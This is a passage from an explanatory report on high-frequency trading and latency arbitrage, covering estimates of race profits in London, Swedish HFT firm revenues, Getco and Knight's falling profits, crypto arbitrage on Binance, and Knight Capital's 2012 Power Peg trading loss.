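The study's daily total for these shares averages £105,734, or £26.4 million over 250 days. Including smaller companies raises the daily total to £132,378, or about £33 million a year. The study's headline figure for Britain is about £60 million, nearly twice as much, because British shares also trade on other venues. The economists scaled up using the London Stock Exchange's share of the market, assuming that races elsewhere were worth as much per pound traded. Their estimates for 2014 to 2018 range from £51 million to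 £63 million a year.

If each firm's profits were proportional to the number of races it won, the busiest firm would have made about £13 million a year from British shares, before paying for staff, links and chips.

### From race profits to a 17 percent saving

Dividing the race profits by the value of all trading gives what the economists call the latency arbitrage tax, which was 0.42 basis points. Divided by trading outside races only, the tax was 0.53 basis points. The half-spread that traders paid, measured from the midpoint to the price of the trade, averaged 3.17 basis points. The estimated saving from ending the races is:

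0.53 / 3.17 = about 17 percent

The reasoning extends the earlier condition for the spread, I × s/2 = G, by adding traders who have private information. Suppose J of them arrive each minute, and that the price moves by v after each of their trades. The market maker loses v − s/2 to each one. With races, its income and losses balance when:

I × s/2 = G + J × (v − s/2)

Batch auctions would remove G, the loss on stale quotes, and leave the losses to informed traders. The new and narrower spread, t, satisfies:

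I × t/2 = J × (v − t/2)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives the proportional saving:

(s − t)/s = G / ((I + J) × s/2)

The fraction is the total race profit divided by the total half-spread paid outside races. The economists could measure both amounts.

A person trading £10,000 of shares would save about 53 pence, and a pension fund trading billions would save much more. The calculation assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving, and it ignores the minimum price step.

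Races accounted for about 31 percent of all price impact in the London data. In the American funds, about a fifteenth of price impact disappeared when the microwave lead did. The results come from different markets and years, but they fit the idea that most of the cost of racing remains when several firms are equally fast.

### How much the window matters

The estimated prize depends heavily on how close together messages must be to count as simultaneous. Aquilina and colleagues repeated their analysis with fixed windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

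| Window | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of trading in races, all shares | Tax on all trading (basis points) | Saving without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
| Main method, about 200 on average | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

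A short window leaves out firms that are racing but lack the best equipment. When the news comes from Chicago, such a firm can be milliseconds behind. A long window includes more of these firms, but also messages sent in response to newer information. The main method misses some races, since a firm that can see it is too late may not send an order.

Requiring three participants instead of two cut the number of races by more than half, but the remaining races were more profitable on average, so total profits fell by about a third. In about 12 percent of races, the best price had just changed in a way that suggests someone had posted an unusually generous new offer. Those races may have been contests to accept the offer first, with no news involved.

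The range is wide, but even with the narrowest window, there are nearly 300 races per share per day. The evidence that races are common is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of their cost.

### The $5 billion estimate

The economists estimated the worldwide figure by applying the 0.42 basis point tax to the value of electronic share trading on nearly all the world's exchanges in 2018. This gives $4.8 billion, which implies about $114 trillion of trading. The lowest and highest taxes in the table give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The same method gives $6.5 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets busier and more volatile.

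About $2.8 billion of the 2018 total comes from three American exchange groups, though the study contains no American message data. Race profits in London rose and fell with daily trading volume, which explained about 81 percent of their variation. That relationship comes from 43 days on one exchange and is weak evidence about other countries. American trading is spread across more exchanges and includes more trading in funds that track an index. Both create more opportunities for latency arbitrage, so the London rate could be too low for the United States.

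Shenzhen accounts for another $336 million of the estimate, but its market works differently from London's. According to *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026), the exchange assigns each share to one of ten data channels for the day. A surge of orders at the market's opening can congest the channels, typically causing delays of 30 to 90 seconds. The channels carry the order-by-order data that fast traders need. Ordinary investors, who mostly watch price updates that arrive every three seconds, are largely unaffected. A tax measured in London, where the races lasted microseconds, may be a poor guide to Shenzhen.

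Some of the trading data also include opening and closing auctions, where this kind of race does not arise, and leave out off-exchange trading, where it can. The estimate covers only shares, not futures, government bonds or currencies. Bartlett and McCrary's American figure of $14.4 million looks far smaller, but it covers only the slow consolidated feed. Borrill points out that London had no such feed and that the races there took place at a single exchange.

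### The industry's reply

Before the study appeared, Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative had called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". When the first version came out in January 2020, his successor, Kirsten Wegner, said it "seems to have a political agenda", according to the news report *Ultrafast Trading Costs Stock Investors Nearly $5 Billion a Year, Study Says*. She added that many academics had already debunked the idea.

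FIA EPTA (2020), the European association of firms that trade their own money, gave a more measured response. It welcomed the research but wrote that the method had "several significant shortcomings". The association represented 28 trading firms, which have an interest in the outcome but also know the market well. Its criticism applies more strongly to the estimates of cost, which vary nearly fourfold depending on the window, than to the existence of the races.

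Aquilina and colleagues concede that the tax is too small for households to worry about when saving for retirement. They argue that it still matters to large investors, and that the firms profiting from the races have a strong incentive to keep the current rules.

### Stale prices in dark pools

Latency arbitrage also happens in dark pools, private trading venues that do not display their orders. A dark pool often takes its prices from a public exchange, so faster traders can exploit its copy of those prices when it is out of date.

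Suppose a pool matches buyers and sellers at the midpoint of the London quotes, which are £10.00 and £10.02. News moves the quotes to £10.04 and £10.06, but for a moment the pool still trades at £10.01. A fast firm can buy there from a waiting seller and sell in London at £10.04. The seller may not have been slow, since the pool used the old price.

Aquilina, Foley and colleagues (2023), in *Sharks in the dark*, studied British dark pools using confidential data that identify the participants. They found substantial trading at stale prices, which was very costly for traders whose orders were waiting. High-frequency trading firms almost never supplied the waiting orders. Fast traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 percent of the stale trades, according to Borrill. An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated the potential profit at about £4.2 million a year, roughly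 a fifteenth of the estimate for races on the open exchanges.

The researchers tested a simple remedy, making execution times unpredictable. This stopped fast firms from racing the pool's price updates and reduced costs for those who waited. Batch auctions had a similar effect, according to The Full FX, a trade publication.

### What newer data add

The London data are now more than ten years old. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, extended the evidence to 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023. They trained a program on Nasdaq records from 2009 that show, for 120 shares, whether a high-frequency trading firm was on either side of each trade. The program estimates the firms' activity from 24 public measures, such as trading volume and the number of shares on offer. It estimates aggressive trading and the supply of standing orders separately.

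A one standard deviation rise in aggressive high-frequency trading was associated with 38 percent wider spreads, while the same rise in high-frequency liquidity supply was associated with 28 percent narrower spreads. This difference matches the split among London's top six firms and held throughout the period. The link between liquidity supply and narrower spreads grew stronger during the Covid-19 crisis.

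Aggressive trading was also associated with 18 percent less information reaching prices before companies announced their earnings. That counts against the argument that faster trading makes prices more informative. Firms have less reason to pay for research on a company if fast traders make it expensive to trade on the findings.

Fast firms choose which shares to trade, and spreads may influence that choice, so a correlation between fast trading and spreads does not show which causes the other. Ibikunle and colleagues used past share prices to try to isolate the effect of fast trading, but they trust the direction of their results more than the exact size. They also relied on a model trained on 2009 data, which could have become less accurate over time. When they tested this in Paris, a model trained on 2009 data predicted fast trading as well in 2017 as in 2010.

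In *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026), the engineer Vincent Maciejewski used public feeds to follow more than a year of trading in the main Nasdaq futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The matching engine often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. The most common winning lead in London in 2015 was 5 to 10 microseconds, but the gap between two transactions is not the same as a winning lead. Maciejewski does not try to explain why the orders arrived so close together.

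He also found that the exchange sends at most one packet of market data about every 7.5 microseconds. If ten transactions happen almost at once and each is reported in its own packet, the last packet leaves nearly 70 microseconds after the first. A receiver that handles each packet in under 7.5 microseconds never falls behind, and the fastest version of his receiver took about one microsecond. A faster receiver can respond sooner to a packet, but it cannot make the exchange send the next one earlier.

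*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports a peak in reaction times at about 29 microseconds in one exchange's data. Trading programs need only a few microseconds to decide, so most of the delay comes from the round trip through the exchange's systems. Data feeds like this one show only the winners of races, so repeating the London count would require message data, which most regulators did not collect in 2021 and which exchanges kept inconsistently.

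## Which firms kept the money: Swedish shares, 2010 to 2014

The London data covered too short a period to show whether the six leading firms stay ahead for years, but Swedish data cover five years. European rules require financial firms to report their trades to a regulator and name both sides. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues used the Swedish regulator's records to calculate what each high-frequency trading firm earned in each share on each day from January 2010 to December 2014. The records cover both exchanges and dark pools, so a firm that bought in Stockholm and sold in London appears as one trader with one gain.

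The sample is 25 shares in large Swedish companies, including H&M and Volvo. The economists counted a firm as high-frequency if it belonged to FIA EPTA, the association that criticised the London study, or if its website described that kind of trading. Twenty-five firms qualified, and 16 of them traded enough to study. Public records show that the 25 firms included Virtu, Getco, Optiver and Citadel Securities, but the regulator's confidentiality rules prevent anyone from matching names to results.

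A firm's daily revenue was the cash from its sales, minus the cash it paid for purchases, plus the closing value of anything it still held. This leaves out exchange fees and all other costs. It also leaves out futures, so if a firm bought shares and sold futures against them, its revenue would include only the shares.

### Timing a firm by its own trades

Regulators' records gave times only to the second, so the economists matched each trade to a commercial data feed with microsecond timestamps. They looked for cases where somebody traded against a firm's standing order and, within a second, the firm sent an order of its own that traded in the same share on the same exchange. The firm can't choose when the first trade happens, so the gap between the two trades shows how quickly it reacted.

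Baron and colleagues set each firm's monthly latency at the 0.1th percentile of its gaps, which is roughly the tenth-shortest gap for a firm with 10,000 such pairs of trades. The measure works poorly for firms that rarely trade in this sequence, but the economists argue that the resulting errors would hide a link between speed and revenue rather than create one.

The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The five fastest firms averaged more than 1,280 microseconds in 2010, but by 2014 their average had fallen to about the leader's level. The average for all firms stayed near 25,000 microseconds because many of them were not trying to be fastest.

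| Across the 16 firms | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day (kronor) | −7,572 | −487 | 6,990 | 31,968 | 61,354 |
| Sharpe ratio | −1.47 | 0.33 | 1.61 | 7.02 | 11.14 |
| Trading per day (million kronor) | 4 | 7 | 64 | 508 | 909 |
| Latency (microseconds) | 42 | 209 | 22,522 | 48,472 | 508,869 |

Each row of the table ranks the firms separately. At the exchange rate of late 2014, about 7.8 kronor to the dollar, the median firm earned about $900 a day from these shares and a firm at the 90th percentile earned about $7,900. At least a quarter of the firms lost money. Together the firms averaged about $33,000 a day, or some $8 million a year, a small sum for an industry that trades worldwide.

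The Sharpe ratio compares a trader's gains with how much they vary:

Sharpe ratio = (average daily gain / standard deviation of daily gains) × √252

Multiplying a daily ratio by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, turns it into a yearly one. If daily gains followed a bell curve, a firm with the median yearly ratio of 1.61 would lose money on about 46 days in 100, and a firm with a ratio of 11.14 would lose money on about 24.

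### First place and the top five

To find out what speed was worth, the economists compared firms within the same month, which removes the effect of busy or volatile markets. They also adjusted for how long each firm held its positions, how large those positions grew, and how often it traded against other traders' quotes. The estimates of daily revenue are:

outside the five fastest: 10,894 kronor

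second to fifth: 10,894 + 15,451 = 26,345 kronor

fastest: 26,345 + 24,639 = 50,984 kronor

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. The two estimates behind that multiple are each only about two standard errors from zero, so the true multiple could be much smaller or larger.

When the economists left out rank, a firm whose reaction time was one standard deviation slower than average earned about 14,000 kronor a day less. Including rank shrank the difference to about 1,000 kronor, which they could not distinguish from zero.

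Within a single month, though, a firm's rank is hard to separate from its reaction time. The estimates for the top places might partly reflect reaction time itself, if saving the last few microseconds is worth far more than saving earlier ones. The change over five years is better evidence that rank matters. The leader became six times faster, but the average firm's revenue showed no reliable trend. A firm that still had the winning time of 2010 in 2014 would probably have been outside the top five.

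### More trades, at about the same margin

The fastest firms earned more mainly because they traded more. A firm outside the five fastest traded an estimated 198 million kronor a day, compared with 399 million for a firm in second to fifth place and 680 million for the fastest. Baron and colleagues found no stable difference in revenue per krona traded.

This is the expected result of a race like the one for the Astoria shares, where a faster connection would have changed who got the $8 but not the amount.

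Two other measurements suggest that fast firms did get better trades. When one of the five fastest firms traded against a quote, the price moved 16 percent further in its favour over the next ten seconds than it did for slower firms. When another trader accepted one of their own quotes, the five fastest kept about half a basis point more than slower firms did. But the price ten seconds later doesn't reflect how a firm eventually closed its position, and revenue per krona varied so widely between firms that a modest advantage would be hard to detect.

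After a sharp move in the Swedish index future, the fastest firms were also more likely than slower firms to trade shares in the same direction, and the top five were less likely to have a stale quote hit. The differences were only about one percentage point.

### When the exchange sold a faster connection

A skilful firm may both earn more and buy better equipment, so speed may not be the cause of its higher revenue. The Stockholm exchange provided a partial test when it offered faster colocation on 14 March 2011 and again on 17 September 2012. Some firms did not upgrade immediately, so the ranking of firms by speed changed. Baron and colleagues compared the month before each upgrade with the second month after it, to give firms time to adapt.

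Three firms moved up the ranking, and their average revenue rose from 9,537 to 52,770 kronor a day. Four moved down, though their average revenue rose slightly, from 31,557 to 32,811. The firms that moved up traded about 120 million kronor a day more than before, while those that moved down traded 50 million less. Margins did not differ reliably between the two groups.

The economists call this evidence suggestive because it rests on seven firms. The gain also looks too large for speed rank alone to explain. Two of the climbers rose in 2011 and one in 2012, and only one firm at a time can be fastest. Even if the climbers had all started outside the top five and taken the best places open to them, the earlier estimates would predict an average gain of about 32,000 kronor, compared with the actual 43,000. The firms chose whether to upgrade, and those that did may also have been improving their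 trading in other ways.

Higher revenue need not mean higher profit if the fastest firms spend more. The regulator's records contain no costs, so the economists used the published accounts of several large firms. In 2014, communications, equipment and other fixed costs took between 18 and 27 percent of trading revenue at Virtu, Flow Traders and KCG, the company formed from Getco and Knight. The smallest of the three, Flow Traders, had the highest share, which makes revenue a fair guide to profit when comparing large firms with small ones. The cost breakdown does not show what it costs to be first rather than third in one market, and it has no separate line for pay.

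### How long a lead lasted

A firm that did well in one month usually did well in the next. A firm with revenue one standard deviation above the average was, on average, 0.63 standard deviations above it the following month, and the equivalent figure for the Sharpe ratio was 0.76. Mutual funds generally show no such pattern, which is a common reason for attributing their good years to luck.

The day-to-day figure for revenue was only 0.24. A lead that faded at that rate would be gone within a week, so the higher monthly figure of 0.63 must reflect lasting differences between firms, which daily luck obscures. Comparing neighbouring months cannot show how long those differences last. If 0.63 is the share of a lead that survives each month, only 6 percent is left after half a year. If instead the firms differ permanently and the rest of the variation is monthly noise, the lead could last for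 all five years.

Firms lost money at first when they began trading a share that was new to them. In their first month they earned 1,900 kronor a day less in that share than established firms, which averaged 1,430. The gap grew to 3,050 kronor in the second month and was too small to measure reliably in the third. They were also slower than the established firms, by about 44 milliseconds in the first month and 135 in the second.

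New arrivals were more likely to give up as well. Their chance of leaving a share on any given day was about 0.2 percent, against 0.05 percent for established firms. (Baron and colleagues' text puts the difference at 1.4 percentage points, ten times too high for the scale of their own results. With 16 firms and 25 shares there were only about 400 possible departures in all.)

These firms were new to a particular share, though some may have been trading other Swedish shares for years. The results show that experience in that share is valuable, but they are weaker evidence that a newly founded firm could not break into the market.

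### Five years without a shake-out

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. The index for revenue in Sweden stayed between 0.275 and 0.354, about what three or four equal firms would produce, with no reliable trend. Over the same period, the number of firms active on an average day rose from about eight to eleven.

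| Half-year averages | First half 2010 | First half 2012 | First half 2014 | Second half 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue per day (kronor) | 166,484 | 265,916 | 348,687 | 192,896 |
| Industry trading per day (million kronor) | 1,626 | 4,167 | 4,280 | 4,888 |
| Revenue per million kronor traded | 100 | 66 | 75 | 44 |
| Revenue as a share of other traders' volume (basis points) | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
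| Herfindahl index of revenue | 0.351 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.344 |

The economists calculated the index for each day and then averaged it, leaving out firms that lost money. Both choices raise the index, because on any single day luck alone gives a few firms most of the gains. The average therefore probably overstates concentration over a whole year. The lack of a trend is more reliable, since the method was the same throughout.

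As firms competed, revenue per krona traded fell by more than half, but trading tripled and total revenue stayed within the same range. Baron and colleagues suggest that the firms were trading more and more to pursue the same number of opportunities. That fits the sniping model, in which the total prize does not depend on how fast the firms are or how many compete.

Other traders paid little. The industry's revenue did not exceed 0.43 basis points of their trading in any half-year, while half-spreads were 2 to 6 basis points. The London tax of 0.42 basis points is about as large, but it includes what the winner of each race gained at the expense of other fast firms. In the Swedish total, the firms' gains from one another cancel out.

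### Earlier results from S&P 500 futures

Three of the four economists had already studied the main S&P 500 future, using confidential data from the American futures regulator for August 2010 to August 2012. In *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) picked out 85 firms that traded very high volumes and held very small positions, both during the day and at its end. In August 2010 these firms accounted for 54 percent of trading.

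The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3, and the top tenth had ratios above 12.7, compared with about 0.3 for the S&P 500 index. Firms that mostly traded against other traders' quotes earned an average of $74,000 a day, while firms that mostly supplied quotes earned $12,600. The industry took in about $1 million a day, or $257 million a year, before costs. That is more than three times the $75 million a year available from arbitrage between the future and SPY, so most of the money probably came from other trades.

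The economists split each firm's gains for August 2010 by how long they took to earn. The aggressive firms typically lost money over the first thousand or so trades in the market and made it back over the next 1,000 to 100,000. At ten trades a second, 1,000 trades take under two minutes and 100,000 take nearly three hours. This complicates the idea that revenue comes from winning races, because speed may have got the firms a good price, but they then had to be right about where the market was going.

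Forty-four percent of the aggressive firms' gain, measured one minute after each trade, came from other high-frequency trading firms.

As in Sweden, there were few winners, and this pattern grew stronger among firms that supplied quotes. Their Herfindahl index for revenue rose from 0.287 in 2010 to 0.545 in the second half of 2012, close to the 0.5 that two equal firms would give. Newcomers to the futures contract earned less than established firms and were more likely to leave. The evidence on speed rank was more mixed. In an earlier draft, *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012) found that rank mattered for aggressive firms, but absolute speed mattered for firms that mixed the two styles.

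### Studies of competition in Canada and Stockholm

A single ranking of all firms assumes that they all compete with one another. Boehmer, Li and Saar (2017), in *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, tested something close to that assumption with Canadian regulatory data. They studied 31 firms trading 52 large shares on 30 days between June 2010 and March 2011: the market's ten best days, ten worst and ten flattest.

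The firms' strategies are secret, so the economists looked for firms that placed orders, cancelled them and traded in the same shares at the same moments. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns shared by many data series. They found three, which resemble arbitrage between exchanges, market making, and short-term bets on price direction. Fourteen firms followed one of these patterns, and together they accounted for 96 percent of high-frequency firms' messages and 79 percent of their trading.

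If Swedish firms specialised in the same way, a firm ranked eighth overall could have been first in its own line of business. That would help explain why firms outside the top five still made money on average.

Boehmer and colleagues treated similar behaviour among market makers as a sign of stiffer competition. Where market makers behaved more alike, most shares had lower short-term volatility. Smaller exchanges also had the best prices more often where competition was more intense. The economists suggest that competing market makers may earn less for their services, but they did not measure revenue.

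Brogaard and Garriott came closer to measuring earnings in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, which followed one Canadian trading venue as high-frequency firms began trading there one after another. Each entrant took volume from the firms already present, and the first entrants had the largest effect. Incumbents narrowed their spreads when the entrant was a market maker, and their trades became worse predictors of the next price when it was an aggressive trader. Revenue data suggest that entry made high-frequency trading less profitable.

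This can be consistent with the Swedish results, where each krona traded also earned less as the industry grew and firms kept up their revenue by trading more. Brogaard and Garriott examined what happened around each new firm's arrival on one venue, while Baron and colleagues added up the whole market over five years. An entrant can take business from its closest rivals without changing the industry's total or displacing the leader.

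Studies disagree about how the entry of high-frequency firms affects other traders. Brogaard and Garriott found that trading conditions on a Canadian venue improved when a high-frequency firm arrived and worsened when one left, especially when only one or two such firms traded the share. According to Boehmer and colleagues, Breckenfelder found the opposite on the Stockholm exchange. The sniping model may explain the Stockholm result, because a lone fast market maker is at no risk of being sniped until a second fast firm enters. The Canadian venue may have attracted more market makers than snipers, but that would leave unexplained why Stockholm did not.

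The Swedish total also covers only 25 shares, and profits across the industry were falling in the same years.

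## Getco, Knight and Virtu: falling profits and mergers, 2009 to 2017

Getco, a Chicago trading firm founded in 1999, was one of the largest high-frequency traders in American shares when the financial crisis ended. It kept its earnings private until February 2013, when it had to publish them to buy a rival, Knight Capital Group. According to DealBook's *In First Disclosure, Getco Reports Years of Sagging Profit* (2013), Getco's trading revenue for the first nine months of 2012 was $414 million, about a third of its revenue for all of 2008, which was therefore about $1.2 billion.

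Knight, a listed company, had a different mix of business. Besides trading for itself, it filled orders that brokers sent for their customers, many of them small investors. The figures below come from GETCO's *Consolidated Financial Statements* and edgar.tools' *Knight Capital Group LLC*, a web page that reproduces Knight's accounts.

| Millions of dollars | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
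| Getco: trading revenue | about 1,200 | – | 865 | 893 | 526 |
| Getco: colocation and data lines | – | – | 55 | 81 | 84 |
| Getco: net income | – | – | 162 | 163 | 16 |
| Knight: total revenue | 939 | 1,162 | 1,149 | 1,405 | 736 |
| Knight: communications and data | 45 | 61 | 70 | 87 | 98 |
| Knight: net income | 178 | 117 | 92 | 115 | −347 |

In 2012 Getco's trading revenue fell by 41 percent and its net income by 90 percent. Knight's loss that year came mostly from a software failure one morning, but its profits had already been well below their 2008 level for three years.

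### Rivals, calm markets and the cost of data

Getco's managers explained the decline in a filing by KCG Holdings (2013), the company formed when Getco merged with Knight. By Getco's calculations, its share of trading in American stocks had fallen from as much as 19 percent in 2009 to about 3 percent in the second quarter of 2013.

Other fast firms probably took most of that business. According to Markets Media, high-frequency traders accounted for 61 percent of American share volume in 2009 and 51 percent around the time of the merger. Without Getco, their portion rose from about 42 percent to 48 percent. The two sets of figures may count trades differently, and their dates differ slightly.

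Calm markets also hurt profits, because people trade less and spreads narrow. Volume and volatility were both low in 2012 and early 2013. Getco's managers said that in calm periods brokers also fill more of their customers' orders themselves, so fewer reach the exchanges where Getco traded. But DealBook reported that Getco's revenue had fallen much more sharply than trading volume in its main markets, so low volume alone cannot explain the decline.

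Thinner spreads are hard to separate from calm markets. In June 2012 Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a committee of the House of Representatives that spreads had jumped during the financial crisis as volatility rose, but were low again. He was arguing that there had never been a better time to invest in American shares (Joyce 2012). Since the busiest shares had traded at the one-cent minimum spread for most of the decade, much of the income that market makers lost after 2009 was probably the extra they had earned during the crisis.

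The bill for data and links grew fastest in the early years. DealBook reported that Getco spent more than three times as much on colocation and data lines in nine months of 2012 as in the whole of 2008. Even so, the accounts allow only a modest role for this cost in the collapse of profits:

fall in profit before tax, 2010 to 2012: 189.7 − 26.4 = $163.3 million

rise in colocation and data costs: 84.1 − 55.2 = $28.9 million

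The extra spending explains about 18 percent of the fall. The rest came from lost revenue, which Getco only partly offset by cutting other costs. Exchange and execution fees stayed at about a third of trading revenue because they fall when a firm trades less. Colocation and data costs did not fall in the same way, and their share of trading revenue rose from 6 to 16 percent.

Getco blamed the fall in profit largely on its investment in new lines of business, which it expected to pay off in 2013. That explanation is hard to reconcile with its accounts, which show that total expenses fell by $197 million in 2012. In the first half of 2013 its trading revenue was $240 million, down from $295 million a year earlier, according to GETCO's *Consolidated Statements of Comprehensive (Loss) Income*.

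Knight's profits fell because its expenses nearly doubled between 2008 and 2011, while its revenue rose by half. Annual pay rose by $253 million, and annual spending on communications and data rose by $42 million. Far more of the new revenue went to Knight's staff, and to the exchanges and brokers it dealt with, than to its shareholders.

### A consultancy's estimate for the industry

Most high-frequency trading firms don't publish accounts, so the usual figures for the whole industry are consultants' estimates. When Virtu was preparing to go public, the reporters Mamudi and Picker cited the best known of these, from the research firm TABB Group, which estimated that fast traders earned about $1.3 billion a year in American shares, down from more than $7 billion in 2009.

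Getco's figures offer a rough check on TABB's 2009 estimate of $7 billion. If fast traders did 61 percent of share trading and Getco did 19 percent, Getco accounted for nearly a third of their volume, and a matching share of the $7 billion would be about $2.2 billion. But Getco's trading revenue from all markets worldwide was about $1.2 billion in 2008 and $865 million in 2010. Either TABB's estimate was too high, Getco earned much less per share than its competitors, or 19 percent was a brief peak.

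The estimate also implies a steep fall in revenue per share traded. The industry's share of market volume fell by about a sixth. Even if total volume had also halved, which would be a very large drop, revenue would have fallen only from $7 billion to about $2.9 billion. To reach $1.3 billion, firms must also have earned less than half as much on each share traded. The direction agrees with Getco's accounts, but the size of the fall depends on an uncertain starting figure.

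### How a constant prize can bring falling profits

All this may seem to conflict with the race between Chicago and New York, where the prize per opportunity stayed at about $4. But a firm's profit also depends on how many opportunities there are, how many of them it wins and what it spends:

yearly profit = opportunities × prize × share won − cost of speed

Suppose there are 10,000 opportunities a day, each worth $4, for a total of $10 million over 250 trading days. If four equally fast firms share them and each spends $1 million a year on links and data, each makes a profit of $1.5 million. Then markets calm down and opportunities fall to 6,000 a day, still worth $4 each, or $6 million a year. If two more firms also buy the same links and data, each of the six takes in $1 million, spends $1 million and makes no profit.

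Getco faced all three changes at once. Its main business was also market making, where the amount earned per share moves with the spread.

### Cryptocurrency arbitrage, where the prize shrank too

The gain from arbitrage stayed constant in the S&P 500 pair, but not in every market. Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *A Truckload of Satoshis*, studied a kind of arbitrage on two cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance and Kraken, and found that traders on Binance became faster while the gain per trade fell.

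In one of their examples, a trader can swap one bitcoin for 30 units of ether, another cryptocurrency, or for 582,012 dogecoin. If each dogecoin sells for at least 0.00005155 ether, going through dogecoin yields slightly more than 30 ether. The researchers call this one-way arbitrage because the trader doesn't return to the coin he started with.

The exchanges' public data do not identify traders, so the researchers had to infer which trades belonged together. They looked for a trade into a middle coin, such as dogecoin, followed quickly by a trade out of it in almost exactly the same quantity. On Binance they found about 402 million likely pairs between August 2017 and May 2023, which made up 0.94 percent of all trading there.

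On Binance, the most common gap between the two trades fell over time from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10 among pairs in which the first order waited in the book. The gap measures how quickly a trader finished the second half of the arbitrage, not how quickly he reacted to a price. Some traders may have sent the second order before learning that the first had gone through.

The median price advantage fell as well. The average was 6 basis points over the whole period but 3.8 at the end, in the spring of 2023. Binance's lowest advertised fee for an order that trades immediately was 2.4 basis points, so two such orders cost 4.8, more than the average advantage that spring. Traders continued anyway, so Nemmi and colleagues suggest that some had negotiated lower fees.

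Private discounts might explain part of the decline in the average. A trader who pays less to trade can profit from smaller price gaps, and adding many small gaps to the data lowers the average even if the large ones are as profitable as before. The simpler explanation is that competition and a more mature market reduced the gaps, and large gaps did become rarer on Binance. On Kraken, a much smaller exchange, traders also got faster, but the gain per trade showed no clear trend and remained larger, at about 20 basis points in the spring of 2023.

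Nemmi and colleagues estimate that the traders on Binance made $73.3 million before fees and $31.2 million after them, or about 8 cents per pair of trades. The real profits may have been lower, because the researchers chose their matching rules partly by looking for pairs that were profitable overall and so cannot count failed attempts. They conclude that hobbyists can no longer compete in this business because they lack the speed, the volume and possibly the discounts.

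### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Competition reduced Getco's profits over several years. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million in less than an hour. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) attributes the loss to a faulty software update.

Knight used a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers, to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was designed to send small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was full.

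The switch was a yes-or-no marker attached to each order. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new trading programme for small investors, and Knight wrote code to take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the same marker. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to Knight's servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.

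At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error called "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but on the eighth the marker switched on Power Peg. In response to 212 small customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders to the market. Over about 45 minutes, these produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74 without owning them, and would have to buy them back.

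Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused Power Peg to run on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The orders also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight presumably bought many shares at prices its own orders had pushed up. It lost about $10 million a minute, and the total loss was roughly four fifths of its pre-tax earnings over the previous three years.

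### The market access rule

In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to exchanges. They must have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight had checks at earlier stages of its system, but not enough where orders left SMARS for the market. No check compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop the orders. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Its main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

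Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to set real prices on Monday morning, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. The SEC accepted that the omission was a drafting error.

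Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the error had already cost, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said in a press release that the case was its first under the rule.

Knight's router was handling ordinary customers' orders, and the SEC did not accuse the firm of removing risk controls to gain speed, as Automated Trading Desk had done. The router's speed let a small mistake add about 90,000 trades a minute, long before the staff could work out what was wrong.

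### The rescue and the merger

The loss left Knight short of the capital that regulators require. Within days, a group of investors including Getco bought about $400 million of preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares. The number of ordinary shares rose from 97 million at the end of 2011 to about 375 million, leaving the original shareholders with roughly a quarter of the company.

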